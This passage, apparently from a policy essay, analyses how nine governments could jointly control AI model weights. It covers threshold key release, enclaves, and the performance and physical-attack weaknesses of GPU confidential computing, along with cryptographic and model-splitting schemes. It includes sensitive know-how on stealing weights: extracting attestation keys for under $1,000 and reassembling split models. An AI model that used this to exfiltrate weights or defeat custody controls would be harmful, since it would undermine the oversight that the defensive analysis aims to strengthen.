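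The keyholders therefore have to review the software before they approve it, and again whenever it changes. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* states that changes to the approved software or its settings can alter the key-release decision. When a security fix is urgent, six governments might have to choose between approving code they have not read and leaving a known vulnerability unpatched.

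### Several key-release services instead of one

The Weight Custody Manifest requires two signatures on the conditions, but the custodian alone runs the broker. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its own design does not cover. Nine states that distrust one another would be unwise to leave the whole key with a broker run by one of them.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to divide this job. The EigenAI service checks whether an operator ran an AI model correctly by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. The operator encrypts each request and reply and publishes them in a log. If someone disputes a reply, a group of verifiers decrypts the record and runs the request again inside enclaves.

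The decryption key is split in a t-of-n scheme among separate key services. An enclave that needs the key sends a hardware statement to each service. Each service independently checks that the enclave is genuine, that it runs the approved software and that the statement is recent. The services then send their shares over encrypted connections. The enclave rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the record, repeats the calculation and wipes the key. A dishonest administrator at one service can give away only one share.

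EigenAI uses this key to protect requests and replies, but the same procedure could release the key to a model's weights. Each of the nine states would run its own service, and an enclave would need shares from six of them. A state could refuse by switching its service off, without having to persuade the operator of a central broker.

The procedure rebuilds the whole key, as Shamir's cheque machine did, and relies on the enclave to wipe it. In EigenAI, that key can open every record encrypted with it, not just the disputed one. Alves and colleagues limit the damage by replacing the key periodically, after which the services reject requests to rebuild the old one. The nine states could limit it further by giving every model its own key.

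The nine checks are also less independent than they look, because each service verifies a statement signed by the hardware and relies on the manufacturer to vouch for that signature. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are all American companies. If the US government could compel one of them to certify a false enclave, all nine services might accept it. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to restrain the US, and adding keyholders wouldn't fix it. Requiring statements from two manufacturers in different countries would help, if suitable chips existed.

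### How often to ask the keyholders

Forethought does not specify whether the founding states would agree once for each model, each time a model started, or more often. How much control they keep depends largely on that choice.

| Arrangement | Delay | What a keyholder can still prevent after release |
|---|---|---|
| One release per start-up | A quorum for every start or restart, then none | The next start, if enough others also refuse |
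| Short leases | Little if software renews them, but a failed renewal stops the model | Use beyond the current lease, if enough others also refuse and the enclave obeys |
| Consent per task | A quorum and a fresh load for every task | The next task, if enough others also refuse |

Many companies already have software that releases a key once per start-up. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* describes Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets in encrypted form. Vault starts locked, and by default a quorum of operators must enter Shamir shares to open it. It then stays open until someone locks it, the server restarts or its storage fails. A single operator with full privileges can lock it at any time, which is useful in an emergency, but reopening it takes a quorum again.

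The default is laborious because every server needs its own quorum. If 100 servers restarted after a power cut under a 6-of-9 rule, the keyholders would have to enter 600 shares. Even if each server restarted once a month, the keyholders would have to assemble more than three times a day on average. HashiCorp recommends that most users let a trusted device or service unlock Vault automatically. The keyholders are then needed only for rarer operations, such as creating new credentials with full privileges. An AI project under pressure to keep its model running would be tempted to do the same.

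**Short leases.** The Weight Custody Manifest also provides for authorisation that expires unless the enclave renews it on a set schedule. If renewal fails, the enclave must stop serving the model and wipe the key. It should also clear the decrypted weights, since they can be used without the key. With one-hour leases, each machine would need 8,760 renewals a year, so the keyholders' software would have to grant them automatically until a person intervened. Under a 6-of-9 rule, any four states could end the arrangement by refusing renewals. A network fault that cut off four states would have the same effect, so the project might choose longer leases to avoid it.

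A lease limits how long a compliant machine can keep running, but it does much less against theft. Copying a terabyte over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so a thief who broke into the enclave could finish well within the hour. The machine also needs a clock that its owner cannot slow down. Siddique acknowledges that teams must supply a suitable time source, and that a change of state in OPAQUE's Python code does not prove that the hardware has erased the key.

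**Consent per task** comes closest to signing. The keyholders approve one job, such as a training run or a batch of tests, and the enclave loads the weights, does the job and then erases the weights. EigenAI follows a similar pattern for each disputed record. The delay depends on how quickly the keyholders answer. If six governments took a day, it would hardly matter for a month-long training run, but it would make a chatbot useless. Even with consent per task, it is the approved software that confines the model to the job, because the key would open the weights for any other job just as well. A FROST signature, by contrast, cannot be turned into a signature on a different message.

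The three arrangements can be combined. Officials could meet to approve new software, training runs and releases of the weights, while their machines renewed hourly leases for everyday use. ICANN and Verisign already divide their work similarly. The leases would also let officials withdraw consent between meetings, which they cannot do with the root.

If the US took over the data centres under this arrangement, it could renew the leases only with the help of five other states. If four refused, the machines would have to stop within an hour, provided that the enclaves withstood attacks by the building's owner. If the US had already extracted the weights, the refusal would stop only the machines that still needed a valid lease to run.

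## Keeping unlocked weights inside protected hardware

Whatever method the nine states use to release the key, the weights end up decrypted on a machine that one of them controls. The plan then relies on an enclave to protect the weights from that state, as an HSM protects a signing key. Today's enclaves resist software attacks fairly well and slow the machine only slightly, but they offer poor protection against an owner who can open the machine.

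### Three parties who do not trust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as involving three parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret. The data owner sends requests and wants to keep them and the replies secret. The service provider owns the machines and wants to assure the other two that it cannot read the weights, requests or replies. Each party treats the others as possible attackers, and the design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, network and storage.

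In Forethought's plan, the nine states together are the model owner, and the state hosting the data centre is in effect the service provider. The host is therefore also one of the owners, with its own share of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a similar case, suggesting that the owner of a dangerous model may want to prevent even itself from accessing the weights, starting with the first training run.

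Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the general case for enclaves. Attackers and insiders can eventually get around ordinary security, so it would help to keep the weights encrypted even on a compromised server. In principle, an enclave could protect a model from training through everyday use, though inference is the easier place to start. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes protecting training code as well, and lists encrypted memory, attestation, and restricted input and output channels among an enclave's requirements.

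This argument fits the nine states, since a host government is about as powerful as an insider can be. But current hardware does not achieve the DeepMind paper's aim of keeping weights "encrypted at all time".

### The path of the weights

The weights pass through the same six places on both the Hopper generation of NVIDIA accelerators, which includes the H100 and H200, and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

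| Place | Hopper | Blackwell (B200) | Who could read the weights there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted | Anyone who gets the key |
| Main processor's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Software and administrators inside the enclave |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Anyone who gets the temporary key for the link |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted | Encrypted | On Hopper, anyone who can tap the links |
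| Accelerator memory | Plaintext behind access controls | Plaintext behind access controls | Anyone who gets past the controls or probes the chip package |
| Arithmetic units | Plaintext | Plaintext | Anyone who can observe the inside of the chip |

The host can copy the encrypted weights from storage at any time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep a copy for years, until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

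On the main processor, the enclave is a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with its own key. The virtual machine receives the model's key and decrypts the file. The host's operating system can read only encrypted memory, but anyone with enough privileges inside the virtual machine can read the weights. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that this can include the data centre's own staff, because administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, can normally open a session inside a confidential virtual machine. EnclaveX therefore gives keys only to an approved application and blocks administrators from copying the application's memory.

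*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that both GPU generations encrypt everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) checked this on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by examining six kinds of transfer. They found that the contents of most transfers were protected, but some information about their timing and order was exposed. They could not inspect the software that moves the weights because NVIDIA does not publish its code.

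*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some later evidence. During a transfer of 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the processor, the decryption software handled 8.44 gibibytes, so the data were encrypted in transit. Weights travel in the opposite direction, but it would be odd for NVIDIA to protect only one direction.

Accelerators that share a large model constantly exchange data. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but Hopper does not. During inference, the traffic is mostly intermediate results, because each accelerator keeps its own part of the weights. A tap on a Hopper link would therefore reveal more about users' requests than about the model.

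**Accelerator memory** is the weakest point, and the sources disagree about whether it is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell encrypts accelerator memory, but its experiments did not include a Blackwell chip. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that on both generations the weights sit in memory as plaintext, because encrypting every access would slow the chip too much. NVIDIA does encrypt memory traffic on one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the processor. Unless NVIDIA documents the same for the B200, the nine states should assume that its memory holds plaintext.

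Access controls protect that plaintext. In confidential mode, the accelerator blocks the host from reading protected memory, and NVIDIA disables the debugging port and performance counters. Gu and colleagues scanned the control settings that a host can address on an H100 and found that 7.94% returned a value with protection off, compared with 0.02% with protection on. That still left 1,042 readable settings, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain their purpose.

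The memory is also hard to reach physically because it sits in the same sealed package as the chip. Gu and colleagues expect that opening and probing the package would probably ruin the chip. Other kinds of accelerator memory are more exposed. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) leaked model weights from a workstation accelerator, though they did not target the stacked memory that server chips such as the H100 use.

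### What the protection costs

Operators would be reluctant to use enclaves that made their models much slower. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a single server with eight B200 accelerators. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same disks and accelerators, and changed nothing else. They tested seven models and several programs for running them.

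Hardware protection slowed text generation by MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, by only about 1.5% on four accelerators and about 3% on eight. Each figure compares the medians of five runs, and two separate sessions on eight accelerators gave 2.8% and 3.6%. In single runs on eight accelerators, the slowdown was larger for short replies, at 14% for 256 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with about 1% for 2,048.

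With standard software, a small model on one accelerator lost between 34% and 39% of its speed, because the accelerator had to wait while each new token crossed the encrypted link. When Asad and Grunseid then used software that copies each token across the link in the background, a larger model on one accelerator typically lost about 1%.

Much of the delay comes from the instructions that the processor sends to the accelerator, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. In one test, each step of generating text took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The software sent about 185 instructions per step, so the extra 12 microseconds on each added up to about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly the whole difference. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay.

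Schambach and colleagues measured worse losses on older hardware, 35% to 63% with a small model on an H200. These losses resemble those with standard software on Blackwell and may have the same cause, but they used different software as well as a different chip.

For the nine states, a loss of 3% would be like giving up 30 accelerators in every thousand, which is a small loss for a real security gain. Loading the model also takes longer, because protection cut the speed of the link from 51.6 gigabytes per second to 3.5. If all eight accelerators loaded at that speed at once, a terabyte would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay matters little even if the states must consent to each task, because six governments would take far longer than 36 seconds to answer.

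The slowdown for training is harder to judge. Asad and Grunseid measured 10% to 13% at the precision they recommend, which would add three or four days to a 30-day run. But they trained on one server, whereas a project building AGI would use thousands. Protection blocks the usual direct transfers between accelerators in different servers, and they did not measure how much the indirect route slows training. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that enlarges the security boundary to include 72 accelerators and 36 processors.

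*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that enclaves are a workable governance tool for small models, but that using them for the largest models will have to wait until accelerators are properly inside the protected boundary. The Blackwell results suggest that protected accelerators are nearly fast enough for this. The results don't show whether the weights would stay secret, because Asad and Grunseid assumed the enclave was secure and measured only its effect on speed.

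### How an enclave differs from an HSM

An HSM also has its key in plaintext while using it. The important differences are how much plaintext there is, how much software can access it and what happens when someone opens the device.

| | HSM holding a signing key | Enclave running a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret held | Tens or hundreds of bytes | About a terabyte, and briefly the key that unlocks it |
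| Trusted software | Built-in code for a few fixed operations | An operating system, drivers, the program that runs the model, and built-in code on several chips |
| Response to opening | Higher-grade devices erase the key | Standard servers have no equivalent |
| Certification | Laboratories test the device, including its physical defences | Mostly attestation and outside research, with physical attacks largely excluded |
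| Number of devices | A handful | Several accelerators for each running copy, and possibly thousands of copies |

**Trusted software.** Part of the enclave's software is open to inspection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, general-purpose program that loads and runs any model, so that it rarely needs to change. All the parties should be able to read its source code. Each can then compile it separately and check that the results match exactly, which shows that nobody has added anything to the finished program. Nine governments could compare their results in the same way that witnesses at ICANN's ceremony compare checksums.

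They could not do it for the code inside the accelerator, most of which is closed. Gu and colleagues had to piece together what the accelerator's components do from patents, public talks and intercepted messages. They identified 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to one of its internal processors. They also cite a dozen studies since 2022 on flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. The manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, but the keyholders must then stop accepting the old version, because an attacker could otherwise choose to run it.

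**Tamper response and certification.** The US and Canadian governments certify HSMs under the FIPS 140-3 standard. At its higher levels, a device must detect that someone is opening it and erase its secrets. An accelerator also deletes its temporary encryption keys when it resets, but an attacker trying to read its memory will avoid resetting it. Certifying the chip's encryption would not solve this, because the memory and server around it would still lack such a physical defence.

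ICANN needs only a few HSMs at two sites, but a popular model might run on a thousand servers, each with a complete copy of the weights, so a thief would need to succeed at only one. If every server had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%.

Weights are harder to steal through a slow leak than signing keys because they are much larger. A flaw that leaks one kilobyte per second would expose a 32-byte signing key in a fraction of a second but would take about 32 years to expose a terabyte of weights. Many subtle leaks that would compromise an HSM's keys are therefore harmless to weights, unless they expose the short key that decrypts the stored weights. That key passes through the main processor's enclave every time the model starts, and a thief who has it needs only a copy of the encrypted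 file.

### Opening the machine

In October 2025, *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its attestation keys with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. The researchers took the keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then make an unprotected machine pass as a genuine enclave. They also extracted other secret keys from an AMD system.

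NVIDIA's accelerators are also vulnerable, because their protected mode depends on a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Splitting the model's key among nine services would not help, since all nine could accept the same false attestation.

Intel and AMD do not dispute the finding. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the finding does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors. NVIDIA aims to resist basic physical attacks, such as a tap on the link between processor and accelerator, but not sophisticated ones.

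This position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing. A customer who rents a server from a large company wants protection from hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest employee. The company has contracts and a reputation to lose, so the customer can reasonably trust it to guard the building.

The nine states can't reason this way, because the party guarding the building is one of those the enclave is meant to restrain. A host government could buy identical servers and practise attacks on them until one worked. It could work in private for months, order its staff to keep quiet, and take the weights long before it openly broke with the other states.

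Spreading the data centres across the founding states, as Forethought proposes, makes this worse. If the model runs in all nine countries, each government has machines it can open. The 6-of-9 rule would still govern the key, but any government that could defeat an enclave could get the weights on its own. Running the model in only two or three countries would reduce that risk but give those countries more power over the compute.

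A state might not need to host the model. If the key-release services accepted any genuine processor, it could buy a server, extract the server's attestation key and use that key in its own laboratory to request the model's key.

### Guards, inspectors and sealed enclosures

Defenders of enclaves can reply that nobody has to leave the host alone with the machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, since the attack, operators have begun to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre and to release secrets only to specific processors on an approved list. Either measure would stop a government from using a server in its own laboratory, and the nine states should adopt both, but they would not restrain the host, because its machines are in the right place and on the list.

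That would require the other states to have people in the building. They could post their own guards, seal the server rooms, and require people from several countries to be present whenever anyone opens a rack. They could also commission enclosures that, like an HSM's, cut the power and erase the secrets when someone breaks in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on securing weights already calls for enclaves protected against physical attack for the most dangerous models.

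These measures would make secret theft much harder. A host that wanted to open a server would have to deceive or expel the inspectors, and the other states could respond by refusing to renew the leases. If the enclosures also worked, a host that seized the building would find no usable weights in the machines and would again need five other states to unlock them.

I would not yet rely on protected hardware to keep unlocked weights from a government that is willing to act openly. An HSM is small and fairly cool, but a B200 drew up to 728 watts in Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, so eight of them can give off nearly six kilowatts. A sealed enclosure would have to release that heat and admit power and network cables without giving an attacker a way in.

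Servers also break down. If 1% of accelerators needed hands-on repair each year, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need about three witnessed openings a day, compared with ICANN's four ceremonies a year. Inspectors who watch that many repairs will sometimes miss something.

Finally, someone could alter the hardware before it arrives at the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as a risk of any enclave, and guards would have little chance of spotting it. The danger is greatest from the US, where the chip companies are based.

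Guards and approved lists are worth having now, because they protect against outsiders and make covert theft by the host much harder. To withstand an open seizure, the states would also need enclosures that reliably erase the weights before anyone reaches them. Until someone has built these for whole racks and tested them against expert attackers, the nine states should assume that any government hosting the running model could take the weights if it were willing to be caught.

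## Running a model that no party holds whole

An enclave hides the weights from a machine's owner, but they are still on the machine. Threshold signing schemes such as FROST avoid this problem for keys, because keyholders can sign without any person or device ever holding the whole key. If the nine states could run a model that way, a government that broke open the servers on its territory would find only its own share.

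Cryptographic methods can hide the weights even from the machines that compute with them, but they make a language model thousands of times slower. Model splitting, which gives each party some of the layers in readable form, is fast enough to use, but part of a model is worth much more to a thief than a share of a key.

### Splitting every weight

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate with data that they hold in shares, without any of them seeing the whole. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, W = [2, 3]. It multiplies each weight by the matching number in the input and adds the results, so the input (4, 5) gives 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. Two parties split W into [1, 5] and [1, −2], which add up to [2, 3], and each does the calculation with its own share:

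- party A: 1 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 29
- party B: 1 × 4 + (−2) × 5 = −6

The results add up to 23, although neither party knows W. Real systems draw the shares at random from a very large range and use arithmetic that wraps around, as in the modulo 17 example, so one share alone reveals nothing about the weight.

Language models also contain nonlinear steps, which the parties cannot compute separately on their own shares. A simple one sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a total of 23 should stay 23. If A and B each apply it to their own results, 29 and −6, they get 29 and 0, which add up to 29. The right answer depends on the total, which neither of them knows, so they have to exchange disguised messages at every such step. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise, in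 which the parties do additions and multiplications efficiently on shares and switch to heavier cryptography for the nonlinear functions.

The parties also have to exchange messages to multiply two numbers when both are held in shares, which happens from the second layer onward. Suppose the next step multiplies 23, held as 29 and −6, by a weight of 4, held as 6 and −2. If each party multiplies its own two shares and they add the results, they get 29 × 6 + (−6) × (−2) = 186, but 23 × 4 is 92.

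Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, explain the standard remedy. Before the calculation starts, the parties receive shares of two random numbers and of their product, say 10, 3 and 30. They subtract the random numbers from the real ones, share by share, and tell each other the results, which add up to 23 − 10 = 13 and 4 − 3 = 1. An eavesdropper learns nothing from 13 and 1 without knowing the random numbers. The parties can now get shares of the answer from their shares of 10, 3 and 30, since

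30 + 13 × 3 + 1 × 10 + 13 × 1 = 92

Like the masks in FROST, the random numbers can be used only once, so the parties need many new ones for every request.

These exchanges take time. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which BERT-base, a small language model that normally answers in under a second, took more than 60 seconds. Nonlinear steps accounted for over 77% of the time. Newer systems are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026), which uses two servers with one accelerator each, cut the delay for the larger BERT model by about a quarter compared with the previous best system of its kind.

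Adding parties slows the calculation further. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the time for a small network from under a second to several seconds, even with no network delay. The nine states would also have to wait for messages to cross oceans. If a model had 80 layers, with ten exchanges per layer and 0.15 seconds per exchange, the waiting alone would add two minutes to every token.

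In return, the states would get nearly everything that FROST offers. The keyholders would have to take part in producing each token, and a state that copied everything on its own machines would have only random-looking numbers. With shares that simply add up, all nine states would have to take part, but Shamir's shares would allow a lower threshold, such as six. But many of the published systems, including SecureRouter, assume that every party follows the instructions and only tries to learn from what it sees. A government might send false numbers, and guarding against that adds overhead.

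### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. A toy version hides each number by adding a secret to it. The owner of the input (4, 5) adds the secrets 10 and 20 and sends (14, 25). A machine with the weights [2, 3] returns 2 × 14 + 3 × 25 = 103. The owner subtracts 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80 and gets 23. Real schemes are far harder to break, do not require the owner to know the weights, and can multiply two encrypted numbers.

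The nine states would encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among themselves. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) notes that an untrusted machine could then run the model while the parties who share the key control its use. In a 6-of-9 scheme, six states would together decrypt each answer, and the model itself would always stay encrypted.

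*HE-OFT* does this for one layer. Several organisations jointly train the last layer of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and that layer stays permanently encrypted. The server applies it to each query, and the organisations together release only the resulting label. A query took between 56 and 255 seconds with a graphics processor, even though the user's computer ran all the earlier layers unencrypted.

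Keyholders cannot tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model, so a dishonest server could send them a row of weights and they would decrypt it. *HE-OFT* proves that such a scheme needs an honest server whenever the keyholders decrypt what the server gives them. This is a risk for the nine states because, in Forethought's plan, the server would belong to one of the governments that the scheme is meant to restrain.

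The other states could repeat the encrypted calculation themselves and decrypt only if the results matched. They could also demand a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. Both would add to an already very large amount of computation.

### The speed of hidden computation

Most published speeds for homomorphic encryption are for hiding a user's prompt, not the model. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that runs Llama 3 on encrypted prompts. They state that they do not try to protect the weights, which their server holds in plaintext. Hiding only the prompt is easier because the server mostly multiplies encrypted numbers by known ones, as in the toy example. If the states encrypted the weights, the machine would have to multiply two encrypted numbers from the second layer onward, even for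 a prompt that everyone could read. The homomorphic figures below are therefore optimistic for the states' purpose.

*PUMA* (2023) uses multi-party computation among three parties. It was the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). *Cachemir* (2026) generates text under homomorphic encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the encrypted calculation over several accelerators. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) keeps each generated token encrypted too, so the user does not have to decrypt it and send it back before the next one is generated.

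| System | Model | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PUMA* | 7 billion weights | One new token | About 5 minutes |
| *Cachemir*, one A100 | 8 billion | One new token | 1.6 minutes |
| Kanpak and Unat, one H100 | 124 million | One new token, never decrypted on the way | 9 minutes |
| Fan and colleagues, one H100 | 8 billion | Reading a 128-token prompt | 6.1 minutes |
| You and colleagues, one H100 | 8 billion | Reading a 128-token prompt | 1.6 minutes |
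| You and colleagues, eight H100s | 8 billion | Reading a 128-token prompt | 25 seconds |

Without encryption, an A100 serving one user needs roughly 8 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model, which is about how long it takes to read the weights from memory at two bytes each. *Cachemir* takes about 12,000 times as long on the same kind of chip, so a 300-token reply would take eight hours.

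In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) generated text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as *Cachemir*. They found that nonlinear functions took more than 70% of *Cachemir*'s generation time, because homomorphic encryption handles only additions and multiplications directly and has to approximate everything else. They moved some of those functions to a second encryption scheme that looks up the answers in encrypted tables. At *ROSETTA*'s speed, the 300-token reply would still take around four or five hours.

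Speed increases less than proportionally with extra hardware. You et al. got less than a fourfold speed-up from eight accelerators. A model with a trillion weights is also 125 times as large as the models in these tests.

The methods are improving quickly, and some uses don't need much speed. An encrypted 8-billion-weight model takes a minute or two to read a short question and return a one-word answer. A group of governments might accept that delay for a rare and important query to a small model, much as ICANN accepts four ceremonies a year, but they could not run a general assistant this way.

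Encrypting only part of the model could make it faster to run. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only the neurons that matter most to the accuracy of an image-recognition network, cutting time and memory by up to 97%. Everyone can read the remaining neurons, so the protection depends on how hard it is to train replacements for the encrypted ones. Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have the original training data, but a government that helped train the model probably would.

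### Giving each party some of the layers

In 2018, Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted a way for several parties to train a model together, with every pass through it requiring each party's consent. They judged both cryptographic methods too slow for training large networks, so they proposed giving each party different layers and asked how hard it is to replace missing parts of a model.

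In one example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also works out how the model should change and sends Alice the corrections she needs for her layer. If either stops cooperating, the model can't run. The machines do the same arithmetic as usual, so the main extra work is sending the intermediate numbers.

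Bob can read his own layers, however, and might be able to train a substitute for Alice's. Martic and colleagues therefore defined a measure of how hard it is to complete a model:

hardness = expected retraining cost ÷ original training cost, for the cheapest retraining method

Hardness compares how much training the attacker and the original model each need to reach the same level of performance. If the original model took 100,000 training steps to reach that level and the attacker needs 40,000 to get back to it, the hardness is at most 0.4. It cannot exceed 1, because the attacker can always start from scratch.

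They measured it on two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and on agents that played dozens of Atari games and 28 levels of a 3D game environment. In each test they trained a network, replaced one layer or block with random numbers and counted the steps needed to repair it. They assumed the attacker had the rest of the model and either all the training data or the game itself.

Recovering full performance took about 40% of the original training in many settings, but recovering a somewhat worse model often took much less. The number of missing weights made little difference, and an AlexNet with roughly ten times as many weights was no harder to complete. The game-playing agents were harder to repair than the image classifiers, because a damaged agent plays too badly to collect useful experience. Recordings of the original agent's play made the repair much easier for the attacker.

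The 40% figure is an upper bound on the hardness. Hardness is defined by the most efficient method that exists, and Martic and colleagues tried only four. A better method would need less than 40%, and nobody has shown how much less. They also point out that an attacker might have saved intermediate numbers from earlier runs, which their tests did not allow for. The attacker could also train on the complete model's answers. The tests date from 2018 and used networks far smaller than today's language models.

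Even a hardness of 40% would not stop a government. If the model cost $1 billion to train, a state that held all the parts but one could complete it for $400 million or less. That might deter a criminal group, but the US would have half the project's data centres and could do the retraining there. In a Shamir scheme, by contrast, a thief who is one share short cannot use computing power to work out the secret from the other shares.

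If the states do split a model, they should divide it between layers rather than give each state a slice of every layer. Martic and colleagues expect slices to be easy to replace, because a common training technique makes networks robust to randomly missing neurons.

### Parts that stop fitting together

A split model is also vulnerable if people can steal its parts one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that large numbers of strangers train and run together over the internet. The aim is to let participants sell access to the model, which works only if nobody can leave with a copy. Each participant's machine handles one stage, a group of consecutive layers. But someone could leave, rejoin under a new name, receive another stage, and repeat this until they had every stage.

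Their answer is to keep changing the stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose stage 1 multiplies its input by 3 and stage 2 multiplies by 5, for a combined factor of 15. Stage 1 multiplies its weight by a random number, say 2, and stage 2 divides its weight by the same number. The weights become 6 and 2.5, which still give 15. Later the two stages repeat this with 5, and the weights become 30 and 0.5. A thief who combines the earlier stage 1 with the later stage 2 gets 6 × 0.5 = 3 instead of 15.

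In a real model the random number is a matrix, a large table of numbers that was 2,048 by 2,048 in one test. Long and colleagues mostly use matrices that rotate or reflect the data without stretching it, which keeps rounding errors small. The two neighbouring stages delete the matrix as soon as they have applied it. A participant who sees one change could connect stages from just before and just after it, so newcomers must wait for two changes before receiving a stage.

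The method adds little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, inference on a model with about a billion weights was 3% slower and used about 10% more accelerator memory. After 10,000 changes, two small language models predicted text as well as before, as long as the machines kept a high-precision copy of the weights on disk. The method also works during training, which took 1.6% longer.

If the nine states trained the model in separate parts from the start, no company would have the whole model to copy before encryption. But Long and colleagues ran their experiments on single machines that simulated many participants, so they have not shown that this works across nine countries.

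They also tested whether a thief could repair mismatched parts by further training. Repairing a billion-weight language model whose layers were taken at different times required at least 60% of the training tokens needed to train a new model to the same accuracy. This figure has the same limitation as the 40% above, because a better repair method might need fewer tokens.

### The chance of collecting every stage

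Long and colleagues give formulas for the chance that an attacker collects a complete model. Let p be the fraction of the machines that the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of time steps. Without the changes, the chance is

[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

The attacker has RT chances to receive a given stage and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^(RT). With p = 0.01, R = 2, S = 8 and T = 1,000, that probability is about 2 in a billion for each stage, so the attacker will almost certainly collect all eight stages.

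With the changes, the attacker must collect every stage within three consecutive steps. The chance of getting a particular stage in that time is about 3pR = 0.06. There are T − 2 such periods, so the overall chance is about

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S = 998 × 0.06^8 = 0.00000017

or 1.7 in 10 million. At 30 seconds a step, however, 1,000 steps take little more than eight hours. Over a year there would be about a million steps, and the chance would rise to around 1 in 5,700. That is still a large improvement for a method that costs 3%.

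The formulas assume that the attacker has a tiny fraction of the machines and that the protocol assigns places at random. Neither assumption would hold for nine governments. If places were random but one state ran a ninth of the machines, that fraction would be too large for the approximation. The exact formula gives that state a 99% chance of collecting all eight stages within the same 1,000 steps. A state with half of the machines, the proportion that Forethought would put in the US, would have an 88% chance of collecting them in any 90-second period.

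The states should therefore give each country a fixed part and never let it hold another. Security then depends on which governments cooperate rather than on chance. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is less secure if a large share of the participants are dishonest. If the holders of all the parts agreed to copy them at the same moment, the random changes would cancel out as usual and the parts would fit together.

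The states could also agree to repeat a prompt, an opportunity that an anonymous volunteer may lack. If the same prompt passes through the model at two different times, someone who saved the intermediate numbers both times may be able to calculate the matrix that connects the old parts with the new ones. Long and colleagues consider this easy to prevent, but it would be harder to prevent among owners who are entitled to use the model and could coordinate their prompts.

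### Refreshing key shares and model parts

The changing stages do for a split model roughly what refreshing does for a shared key. In the 2-of-3 example, a dealer replaced the shares 8, 11 and 14 by drawing a new line through the same secret, 5. The keyholders can also do this without a dealer. Each picks a random line that passes through zero at x = 0 and privately sends the others its heights at their positions, and everyone adds what they receive to their old share. If the three slopes are 2, 4 and 2, they add up to 8:

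- keyholder 1: 8 + 8 × 1 = 16
- keyholder 2: 11 + 8 × 2 = 27 = 10 (mod 17)
- keyholder 3: 14 + 8 × 3 = 38 = 4 (mod 17)

The new lines add nothing at x = 0, so the secret is still 5. The shares happen to be the same ones the dealer issued in the earlier example.

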